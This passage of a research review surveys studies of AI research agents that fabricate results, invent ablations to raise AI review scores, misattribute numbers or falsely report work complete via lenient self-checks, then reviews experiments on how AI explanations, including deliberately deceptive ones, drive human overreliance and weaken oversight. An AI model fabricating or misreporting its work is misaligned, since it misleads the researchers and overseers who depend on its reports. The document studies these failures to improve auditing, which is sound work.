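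Comparing the code with the paper's method can miss that the code never produced the reported numbers, and rerunning the code can miss that it uses a different method from the one in the paper. The auditing tool that Shen and colleagues built therefore does both. It lists the paper's claims, finds the code behind each one, and then runs the experiments. It is allowed to fix small problems such as a wrong file path, but not to change the method.

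Missing files often make an audit impossible. Shen and colleagues had to set aside 92 of 188 projects by automated research agents, mostly because a dataset or a trained model was unavailable. They class these projects as unverifiable, which is fairer than calling them false, but their error rates apply only to the other 96.

### How a failed run becomes a result

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *MLR-Bench*, reported that coding agents produce fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases. Other researchers often repeat this figure, but it comes from only ten machine-learning tasks, all carried out by Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. The agent's logs show how this tends to happen:

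1. The agent writes code for an experiment and runs it.
2. The run fails, for example because of a programming error or a missing software package.
3. The agent doesn't stop or report the failure. It writes code that generates plausible results.
4. The generated results go into the output files, and the paper presents them as findings.

In this system, a separate step writes the paper from the saved outputs, so a placeholder in those outputs can be reported as a finding even if the model writing the paper invents nothing. The coding agent generated fake results even when explicitly instructed not to.

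Human reviewers caught some of these results because the numbers made no sense. In one paper, random sampling scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. AI judges that could also inspect the code found more cases, including some where the numbers looked reasonable. Ten tasks are too few to establish a general rate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now a very old model, so the 80% figure is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The sequence of steps is more useful, because later models have repeated parts of it.

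*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 33 scenarios each, for a total of 231 runs. The models could not complete any of the tasks honestly, so the right response was always to admit that the task was impossible as set.

In one scenario, a sensor data file contained column headings but no readings. Claude reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows. It gave a bearing temperature of 62.3°C, named four machines that were not in the file, and drew up a maintenance schedule for them. An engineer who saw only the report would have had no reason to suspect that the file contained no data.

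Human annotators judged 36 of the 231 runs (15.6%) to be outright misconduct. In total, 34.2% of runs involved either misconduct or other serious flaws. The sensor report was Claude's only case of misconduct, while Kimi 2.5 Pro had 12. These rates come from scenarios that Yang and colleagues designed as traps, so they don't show how often the same models would fabricate results in ordinary research.

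The most consistent result was that all seven models made up data in all three scenarios where data was missing. The annotators classed 7 of these 21 runs as misconduct and passed 4, presumably because some models disclosed what they had done. When Yang and colleagues removed the pressure to complete the task from the instructions, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models still made up data just as often. The instructions mainly affected whether the models admitted it, which matters a great deal to a reader because a clearly labelled placeholder can do little harm.

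Models also invented explanations for data they should have questioned. Kimi noticed that measured flame speeds jumped suddenly at a pressure of about 82 kPa, although the speed should have fallen steadily as pressure rose. It described the jump as evidence of two combustion regimes and offered four physical explanations, without ever considering that the measurement might be wrong.

### Reviewers who see only the paper

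Some automated research systems use AI reviewers to improve their drafts. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) found that this can lead a system to fabricate experiments. The system it tested used Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Code to try to improve on methods from published papers. AI reviewers sometimes complained that a draft had too few ablation studies, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a method to see how much it matters. The writing agent often invented some in response, and the review score went up.

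The reviewers couldn't detect this because they saw only the manuscript. Miyai and colleagues point out that such a reviewer couldn't tell even if every ablation in a paper were fictional. A careless invention might contradict another part of the paper, but an agent can easily make its inventions consistent with the text it is revising. Much stronger reviewers should have the same problem. They may be better at spotting implausible numbers, but a plausible result looks the same whether or not anyone ran the experiment.

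Miyai and colleagues found that telling the writing agent not to invent data wasn't enough to stop it. Giving it a detailed, well-organised summary of the real results helped more, but two of the three finished papers they released still described additional experiments that were never run. They warn that these fabrications often appear in the ablations and analysis rather than the main results, and that even human reviewers may miss them there. They also generated several versions of each paper, and found that some versions with higher review scores contained more false numbers and claims than the ones they released.

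For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code each write 39 papers across 13 areas of computer science. An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.42 for human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. When AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, the average score fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.86 for Kimi Code and 0.42 for Codex. Some of the drop may have come from using different reviewers, but people then checked the papers against the files and found many real problems.

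| Agent and model | Paper didn't match the files | Paper had fabricated references | Experiments were too limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Kimi Code, Kimi K2.5 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

A mismatch could be a false result, a wrong setting, or a component missing from the code, so the 77% for Kimi Code doesn't mean that 77% of its papers had invented results. Zhang and colleagues did find invented results, as well as comparisons with methods the agent had never run. Fabricated references included real papers cited with the wrong authors or publication details.

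All three agents had the same short guidelines, so the large differences must come from the models or the software around them. Codex also planned fewer experiments, about 6 per project compared with 13 for Kimi Code, and often presented its work as a pilot study. A less ambitious paper contains fewer claims that can turn out false, but it may also be less useful.

### The newest agents

The most recent large audit is *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups, producing 135 papers. The researchers told the agents the judging criteria, including that every number had to trace back to a log. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers could restart them for up to five further rounds if they stopped too early.

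GPT-6 Astra graded each paper and its files four times. A paper passed the integrity check only if it met every condition, and 114 of the 135 failed. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 papers passed, and how many had two of the most common problems.

| Agent's model | Passed the integrity check | Falsely claimed completed work | Gave numbers that contradicted the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
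| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 11 | 14 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0 | 12 | 14 |

About half the papers, 68, claimed work that the agent had not completed. Even more, 90, did not match their own code. Failing a paper for breaking one condition is strict, but the six weakest agents would still have had no passes if papers had needed to meet only 90% of the conditions. GPT-6 Astra's results show that an agent can carry out long research projects without making many false claims. But several other models at or near the frontier in August 2026 made false claims in most of their papers, so buying a recent model does not guarantee accurate reports.

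An agent can falsely report that work is complete without making up data. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of mathematical function at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check whether all the experiments had finished. The program used the launch script's list, so it reported that 41 out of 41 runs were complete, even though the agent had never scheduled four of the planned runs. The agent trusted this program in its later reviews. Lee and colleagues examined the records of 64 projects by hand and found that agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58 of them.

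Because GPT-6 Astra was grading its own papers along with everyone else's, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the 135 papers. Claude passed 12 of them and GPT-6 Astra passed 6, so the pass rate depends heavily on the judge. But both judges rated the papers by OpenAI's agents as the most reliable, so favouritism towards OpenAI is unlikely to explain the ranking.

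### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of these, 211 were actual results. For 158 of the results, the agent's files contained the same value for the quantity that the paper described. The other 53 were unsupported. Six of them appeared nowhere in the files, and 47 were real values that belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed in this way.

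| What the paper reported | What the number really was |
|---|---|
| 0.9992 as the accuracy (fidelity) of the proposed quantum method | The fidelity of the method it was supposed to improve on |
| 0.045 as the proposed method's error | The standard deviation from a different experiment |
| An average over three runs | The result of a single run, or a different measure of error |
| 1.57 as the increase in the number of quantum operations | A time of 1.57 seconds |

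Searching the agent's files for a reported number can catch an invented number but not a misattributed one, because a misattributed number does appear in the files. In the hand-labelled samples, a simple search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. One paper gave 0.1000 as a result, and that value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match was a training setting. A misattributed number may also look plausible, because it often comes from a similar experiment. Rerunning the code may not help either, since the rerun could produce 0.9992 again for the older method. To find the mistake, an auditor has to work out which run produced the number and compare that run with the sentence in the paper.

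AI systems also have difficulty detecting misattributed numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 19 of the 47 when it saw the same evidence that the human annotators started from, which was the text around each number and the three closest matches from the files.

A search also often misses invented numbers when an agent has saved a huge amount of output. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly changed the last digits of numbers from the papers, about 88% of the changed values still matched something in the files. An invented number might match by accident, but the labels around the match would be less likely to fit.

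The finding that most unsupported numbers are misattributed has two limits. The researchers left out whole numbers, so their sample couldn't include errors such as a paper claiming ten runs when the agent had done nine, or 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. The original judge found both errors. A number can also match a results file that contains placeholder data. The fake results from 2025 could pass this test if the agent had saved them under the right names. The 81% therefore describes how reported numbers differ from saved results, not how often those results come from real experiments. However, the judge found only 2 papers out of the 135 with results that an agent had typed in and presented as computed, so this cruder fabrication seems rare among the newer agents.

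An automatic judge can also miss problems outside the headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that confirms a number only if the words around it match the labels in the results file. It confirmed 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers but only 14% in those of Claude Opus 5.5, which had done well with the judge. The program misses many correct numbers, so the other 86% aren't necessarily wrong. But the judge checked each paper against only two or three conditions about tracing numbers. The researchers hypothesize that Claude Opus 5.5 reported the main results carefully and the rest less carefully.

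### Agents that catch false results

The most encouraging evidence comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, six days for each, and $3,000 to spend on running the model. In each project, an orchestrating agent delegated work to subagents. The researchers then read the logs and code.

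They found five cases where a subagent invented or misrepresented results. The orchestrating agent, which had been told to double-check the subagents' work, caught all five, and none reached the final papers. The agents also dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. In one project, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. In the other project, a new test seemed to turn a negative result into a positive one, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. GPT-5.6 Sol later attempted one of the two questions and also reported a negative result.

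The agents' papers were still poor, and the people who wrote the original papers rejected both in review. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few ways of detecting a problem, failed, and concluded that the problem could not be detected. The agent had reported its experiments honestly but drawn a much broader conclusion than they supported.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Lee and colleagues, where the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, failed the integrity check on all 15 papers. The instruction to double-check may have made a difference, but the study did not include a comparison without it. Two projects are also too few to show that an orchestrating agent would usually catch such errors. The researchers could count only the errors that they or the agent noticed.

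The two studies also used different criteria. Kirgis and colleagues looked for agents that hid or misrepresented their work to support a more impressive conclusion. Lee and colleagues failed a paper for any mismatch on their list, whether or not it made the results look better. A paper that honestly reported a negative result but claimed ten runs when there were nine could fail Lee and colleagues' test but pass Kirgis and colleagues'.

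## Do explanations make people accept wrong answers?

In most experiments on whether people accept an AI's answers, explanations made them accept more answers, including wrong ones. In a few, explanations helped people catch mistakes. The difference seems to depend partly on whether readers could check what the explanation said. An auditor with an agent's code and logs can find the false results in its paper, but most people who use AI have only an answer and its explanation when they decide whether to accept the answer.

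### More acceptance or better judgement?

Researchers call accepting a wrong AI output overreliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat it as a behaviour rather than a feeling. A programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole has overrelied on the AI, even if they say they don't trust it much. Researchers therefore count the answers people accept in experiments, instead of only asking how much they trust the system.

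Explanations can make people more willing to accept any answer, or better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose that without explanations, a reader accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. If explanations raise these rates to 75% and 55%, the reader accepts more answers of both kinds, but the gap is still 20 points. If the rates instead change to 75% and 25%, the gap grows to 50 points, and the reader has become much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

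Whether greater acceptance does harm depends on how often the AI is right. If *a* is the share of its answers that are right, then

change in accuracy = a × (rise in right answers accepted) − (1 − a) × (rise in wrong answers accepted)

Suppose an explanation makes people 15 percentage points more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. Their accuracy rises by 12 points if the AI is right 90% of the time, but doesn't change if the AI is right half the time. An explanation that only persuades can therefore make people more accurate on average while making them accept more of the AI's mistakes.

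Bansal and colleagues showed in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021) that explanations make people agree with an AI's recommendations more often, whether or not the AI is right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati recount this finding in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). The 2021 study predates chatbots that explain almost every answer in fluent prose.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

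Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested chatbot explanations on 308 people. Participants answered hard, two-choice factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Each person saw eight of its responses, half of them wrong. The responses came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
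|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The first gap is negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Explanations made people accept both right and wrong answers more often. The increase was larger for right answers, so people given an explanation were correct slightly more often overall (47.7% compared with 44.5%). But Kim and colleagues don't report a significant difference between the two increases. People who saw an explanation for a wrong answer accepted it about five times out of six.

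Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10 points. This is surprising because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. Participants were right 60.1% of the time when they clicked and 49.2% when they didn't, although people who click may be more careful in other ways. In written comments, 45 participants said they had gone against Theta when a source contradicted it. Others said that just having sources made an answer more credible, which would also make answers with invented sources seem more credible. The researchers found that the links in their experiment were real and relevant.

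Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One from Theta put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. There were only three such explanations, and the researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so those questions may have been easier for other reasons. Still, anyone can catch this kind of mistake by comparing the two numbers, without knowing anything about South America.

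### Five ways to present an exam answer

Palod and colleagues compared more kinds of explanation, using problems from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Their participants were high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. There were 25 people in each of five conditions:

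- Answer only: no explanation.
- Reasoning trace: everything R1 wrote before it answered.
- Summary: a short version of the trace by another model.
- One-sided: a justification by DeepSeek V3, a different model, which the researchers had told to explain why the answer was correct.
- Two-sided: arguments by V3 both for and against the answer.

According to the abstract, traces and after-the-fact explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct, and only two-sided explanations helped them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The detailed results are less clear-cut.

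| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| One-sided | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Two-sided | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Seeing the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not raise acceptance of wrong ones. Only the one-sided justification made people accept more wrong answers, by 4 points. Every kind of explanation widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers, and traces widened it as much as two-sided explanations did. People who saw traces and people who saw two-sided explanations both judged 60.4% of the answers correctly.

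The paper also gives figures for precision (P), the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall (R), the share of right answers that people accepted. These provide a check on the table. Because half the answers were wrong,

share of wrong answers accepted = R × (1 − P) ÷ P

For the trace, this is 0.760 × 0.421 ÷ 0.579, or about 55%. The same calculation gives 53% for the answer alone, 58% for the one-sided justification and 47% for the two-sided one. These are all within about a percentage point of the figures in the table, so the conclusion is the same whichever set you use.

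Part of the confusion comes from Palod and colleagues' definition of "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 41% to 44% for the other groups. Every kind of explanation therefore helped by the paper's main measure.

The sample is also too small to settle much. Each condition produced only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so even if those judgements were independent, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 14 points between two groups. The 4-point rise with one-sided justifications and the 7-point fall with two-sided ones are well within that range, and Palod and colleagues don't report significance tests for them.

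Two-sided explanations still seem worth testing on more people, although they may work partly by making readers more cautious about everything. The two-sided group accepted wrong answers 11 points less often than the one-sided group, but it also accepted right answers 6 points less often. In one example, where R1 had solved an integral correctly, the case against its answer listed mistakes that someone could make, such as getting a sign wrong or forgetting to halve a result, but didn't identify any in R1's solution. A model can produce doubts like these about any answer, so they would be much more useful if they were more specific when the answer was wrong.

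Participants said that 83.0% of the one-sided justifications helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the traces. But a model other than R1 wrote those justifications, so the text least connected to R1's work seemed to explain it best. Participants also accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful, compared with 35.6% when they didn't. Of the answers they accepted after finding the trace helpful, 44% were wrong.

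### Persuasion and deliberate deception

If people accept wrong answers because the writing is fluent, more persuasive writing should make the problem worse. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Participants used a few facts about a student or an adult to predict whether the student would pass a class or whether the adult earned more than a certain income. They also saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

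People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. Making the explanation more persuasive didn't add to this effect. Reliance seemed to drop with the most extreme style, which also slowed people down. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between any of the conditions. The researchers had instead expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and lower accuracy.

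Marusich and colleagues then looked separately at the AI's right and wrong predictions. Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which would explain why people hadn't become more accurate by following a fairly accurate AI more often. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than their main result, but it suggests that an ordinary explanation in a neutral tone may be enough to cause overreliance.

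Some explanations are designed to mislead. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 589 people to judge whether news headlines were true. After rating each headline, participants saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their rating. About half saw only the verdict, and the rest also saw an explanation. The AI's verdict was deliberately wrong about half the time.

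Wrong verdicts increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more when they came with an explanation. Deceptive explanations also changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. One reason may be that a writer can invent any number of details about a fake event, but there is often little to say truthfully about something that never happened. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), includes an example in which a false headline said that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation could only report that the organisation had said nothing about one, while the deceptive explanation described a nationwide bus tour with stops in several cities, including Raleigh.

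The experiment tested deception under favourable conditions, because the researchers ranked and filtered several GPT-3 explanations for each headline and used the best. The earlier version also included trivia questions, and its example from that set seems to be labelled backwards. It treats the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true and calls an explanation that the box is bright orange deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. The 2025 version reports only the headlines, so this mistake doesn't affect its results.

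Deceptive explanations were less credible when their conclusions didn't follow from their claims. For example, one explanation supported a headline about the broadcaster Newsmax planning to expand by saying that the network backed Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Both claims could be true even if Newsmax had no plans to expand. A reader can notice this gap without looking anything up, but can't detect a deceptive explanation this way if its claims are false and its logic is sound.

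### A mole that looked like melanoma

Medical advice is harder to check, because a reader may see what an explanation describes without knowing what it means. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026). They asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An image classifier gave its prediction for each photograph and was wrong about two.

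Participants saw one of four displays. The table shows how much their accuracy changed with the AI's help, in percentage points.

| Shown to participants | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Also a heat map of important regions | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Also similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Also a written explanation by GPT-4V | +13.4 | −21.1 |

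Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Wrong predictions did significantly more harm when they came with a written explanation than when they were shown alone. But the AI was right on ten of the twelve images, so people who saw written explanations still gained the most accuracy overall, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. The overall differences between the displays weren't statistically significant.

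On these figures, adding a written explanation raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. The explanation would therefore reduce average accuracy if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time, assuming people kept following the AI as readily. Average accuracy also doesn't reflect how serious each error is, which matters in medicine. Mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole can be fatal, while the opposite mistake may lead to an unnecessary appointment.

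The written explanations rarely contained anything invented, but they often cited ambiguous signs that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the classifier predicted melanoma from a photograph of an unusual-looking but harmless mole. GPT-4V then wrote that the mole's two halves didn't match in shape, which is a recognised warning sign. Harmless moles can be asymmetric too, so someone who checked the photograph and agreed with the description would still have been misled unless they knew how much asymmetry matters.

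The effect of explanations "fades sharply, though not completely" with clinical training, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI. The study also tested 153 primary care physicians on identifying skin diseases from photographs. The AI's help raised the accuracy of their first choice by about 21 points, and its mistakes barely affected them.

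However, this doesn't prove that the physicians resisted bad advice. Without AI, they got only 11.5% of the diagnoses right, so wrong advice couldn't lower their accuracy much. Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, and found that they were more often "deferential" than the physicians, meaning that they were right only when the AI was right. This comparison is fairer because the task was the same, but the measure also counts people as deferential if they reject the AI's wrong diagnosis and then give a different wrong one. The students may have deferred to the AI more, or they may have known less.

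Physicians can probably overrely on explanations too. When they saw the AI's diagnosis before making their own, the share who were deferential rose, with the largest rise (19 percentage points) for written explanations. That figure is very uncertain because each condition had only about 19 physicians. Written explanations did have one clear benefit, which was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI. This could help them decide when to get a second opinion.

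### Explanations that helped people catch mistakes

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 80 university students answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The questions were multiple choice, each based on a short passage. ChatGPT-5 suggested an answer to each one and was right about six of the ten. Each condition had 20 students, who earned money for every correct answer.

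| Shown with the AI's answer | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Chose the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw AI explanations accepted more of the right answers and corrected more of the wrong ones. Greater trust alone can't produce both effects. They were also the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. Probabilities didn't help, perhaps because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

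The result comes from only 20 students in each group, and the improvement on the AI's mistakes is 38 corrections out of 80 instead of 22. The paper also gives the same test statistic for these corrections as for overall accuracy, probably because of a copying error, so it isn't clear how statistically strong the finding is. And because each question had several options, a student who failed to correct the AI may have rejected its answer and chosen another wrong one. Even so, the effect is large, and it goes in the opposite direction from most of the earlier results.

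Explanations can also help experts. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with an AI's predictions, and then with explanations as well. Explanations raised their average accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%, though only 34 dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

### What could the reader check?

Many of these results fit the account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), which argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier, but should do little if checking remains hard.

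The LSAT questions fit this account well. Everything needed to answer them is in the passage, so a reader can reread the sentence an explanation points to. If the explanation relies on something the passage doesn't say, the reader has a good chance of noticing. The participants who predicted whether a student would pass a class couldn't look up the outcome, and GPT-4o had only the same facts about the student that they did. It could interpret those facts convincingly, but participants couldn't test the interpretation before choosing.

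Comparisons between experiments are weak evidence because the tasks, models and participants differ. Kim and colleagues' experiment is a better test because the questions and the chatbot's answers stayed the same. Adding an explanation made people accept more wrong answers, but they accepted fewer when given a link they could check.

Cohen and colleagues also tested visual puzzles in which people work out the missing picture in a pattern. As with the LSAT questions, everything needed to check an explanation is on the page. Yet in an experiment with 100 students, AI explanations didn't improve accuracy over the AI's answer alone. Another 27 students saw the AI's answer first and then an explanation. The answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. After the explanation, their accuracy was 48.8%, but the explanation made them more confident.

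Cohen and colleagues suggest that people have to translate a written explanation back into shapes and positions, which takes effort. If so, the explanations didn't make checking easy enough, and the result is consistent with Vasconcelos's account. But the explanations may also have been worse. They came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model that struggled to count the shapes in some puzzles until the researchers supplied the numbers. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which reason is right.

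The results for expert explanations in the LSAT experiment are harder to explain. Students could check these against the passage too, but they did much worse with them than with ChatGPT-5's explanations. Students rated the AI's explanations as clearer (4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.7), which may have made them easier to check. If so, the fluency that makes a wrong explanation convincing can also help readers find its mistake, as long as they have something to check it against.

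The reader's own knowledge matters as well. When participants in Palod and colleagues' study said they didn't know how to solve a problem, they judged 46.7% of the answers correctly with no explanation and 51.2% to 58.9% with one, depending on the kind. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they did best with no explanation, at 80.0%, probably because they could compare the AI's answer with their own. These figures are rough, because each condition had only about 200 judgements to divide between these groups. But they suggest that people can get some help from an explanation of a problem they couldn't have solved alone.

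Checking an explanation can confirm the answer, but not how the model reached it. Every step of ChatGPT-5's argument about an LSAT passage could be right without describing how the model reached its conclusion, as with Claude's account of adding 36 and 59.

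## Do people end up checking the explanation instead of the system?

An explanation can survive a careful reading and still misdescribe the system, so it matters whether people treat reading it as a check on the system. The argument that they do has four steps:

1. AI systems and the records of their work are too large to inspect, so people read explanations instead.
2. People judge an explanation mainly by how it reads.
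3. How an explanation reads is a poor guide to whether it is faithful.
4. So when people approve an explanation, their approval carries little information about the system.

The last step follows from the other three, but each of those holds only to a degree. People do inspect some records, and some false explanations are unconvincing. The value of an approval depends on how often people check the records and how many errors they can catch by reading the explanations.

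### What fewer checks would cost

As an invented example, suppose agents submit 1,000 work reports and 300 are wrong. Checking each report against the files and logs catches 90% of the wrong ones, while reading only the report catches 10%. Neither method rejects a correct report.

If reviewers only read the reports, they approve 700 correct ones and 270 wrong ones. This reduces the share of wrong reports from 30% before review to 27.8% of those approved. If reviewers check every report against the records, they approve 700 correct reports and 30 wrong ones, which reduces the share to 4.1%.

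Most teams would check some reports and only read the rest. If they pick a share *c* of the reports at random to check, then

wrong reports missed = 300 × [0.1*c* + 0.9(1 − *c*)]

| Share checked against records | Caught by reading alone | Wrong reports caught by checking | Wrong reports caught by reading | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| 20% | 10% | 54 | 24 | 222 |
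| 20% | 40% | 54 | 96 | 150 |

When the share of reports checked falls from 50% to 20%, missed reports rise from 150 to 222. To bring that number back to 150, reviewers would have to catch 40% of wrong reports by reading, four times the previous rate.

The share of reports that get checked can fall even if no one finds the reports more convincing. A team with time for 500 checks can check half of 1,000 reports but only a fifth of 2,500. With 2,500 reports and the same error rates, it would miss 555 wrong reports.

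### Why people stop inspecting

The obvious reason people check less is the volume of work. At OpenAI and Anthropic, agents already do more hours of work than the people responsible for them could watch. But people may also check less because the systems are usually right. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that companies will find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to check AI as it becomes more reliable. Modern tools fail rarely but unpredictably, so a reviewer may find only one error in 100 outputs.

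Surveys have found similar results. Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* (2025) reports that Microsoft researchers found that the more confidence workers had in generative AI, the less they relied on critical thinking. One worker said they used AI to save time and "don't have much room to ponder over the result". This is a correlation in self-reported data, and people may reasonably think less about tasks where AI rarely fails.

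Some people don't read the explanation either. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* discusses a study by Alex Chan of how much people want explanations from AI. Rand (2026) describes the experiment in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*. Participants played lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans, and an AI system flagged one borrower as riskier than another. Participants could choose to see why, which might have revealed whether race or gender had affected the rating, but they often declined. They were most likely to skip the explanation when their bonus depended on repayment of the loan.

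These participants used neither an explanation nor a check, so they hadn't confused the two. For a company that adds explanations to make oversight possible, this result is at least as bad as that confusion would be.

The evidence from programming is less gloomy. The longer code reviews that Chen and Stratton found suggest that reviewers were not simply approving agents' changes without checking them, although a longer review can still consist mostly of reading.

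### Can readers recognise a faithful explanation?

Aziz (2026) studied this question directly in a master's thesis at LUT University in Finland, *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*. Eight people rated explanations of how a system had classified 100 pieces of text for hate speech. They saw four versions of each: the label alone from BERT, an older language model; an explanation by a GPT model working alone; a GPT explanation of BERT's label; and a GPT explanation that also used scores estimating how much each word had contributed to that label.

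Participants rated every version for plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness. Their faithfulness ratings barely correlated with measured faithfulness (r below 0.03 in every comparison). Adding the word scores raised perceived faithfulness by about 0.17 points on a five-point scale, but didn't help people tell which explanations were faithful. Trust ratings for incorrect classifications were 96% to 98% as high as those for correct ones.

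However, the thesis measured faithfulness by comparing explanations with the words marked in one of its datasets as the reasons for a label. A classifier could have relied on different words, so the near-zero correlation is weak evidence about whether people can recognise faithfulness to a model. The 9,600 ratings also came from only eight people, whose habits may not be typical.

In a larger experiment, *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline with an AI assistant's help. The assistant's suggestions came in 11 styles. In some, the model gave its reasons before or after the headline, and in others the researchers had told it to give a false explanation.

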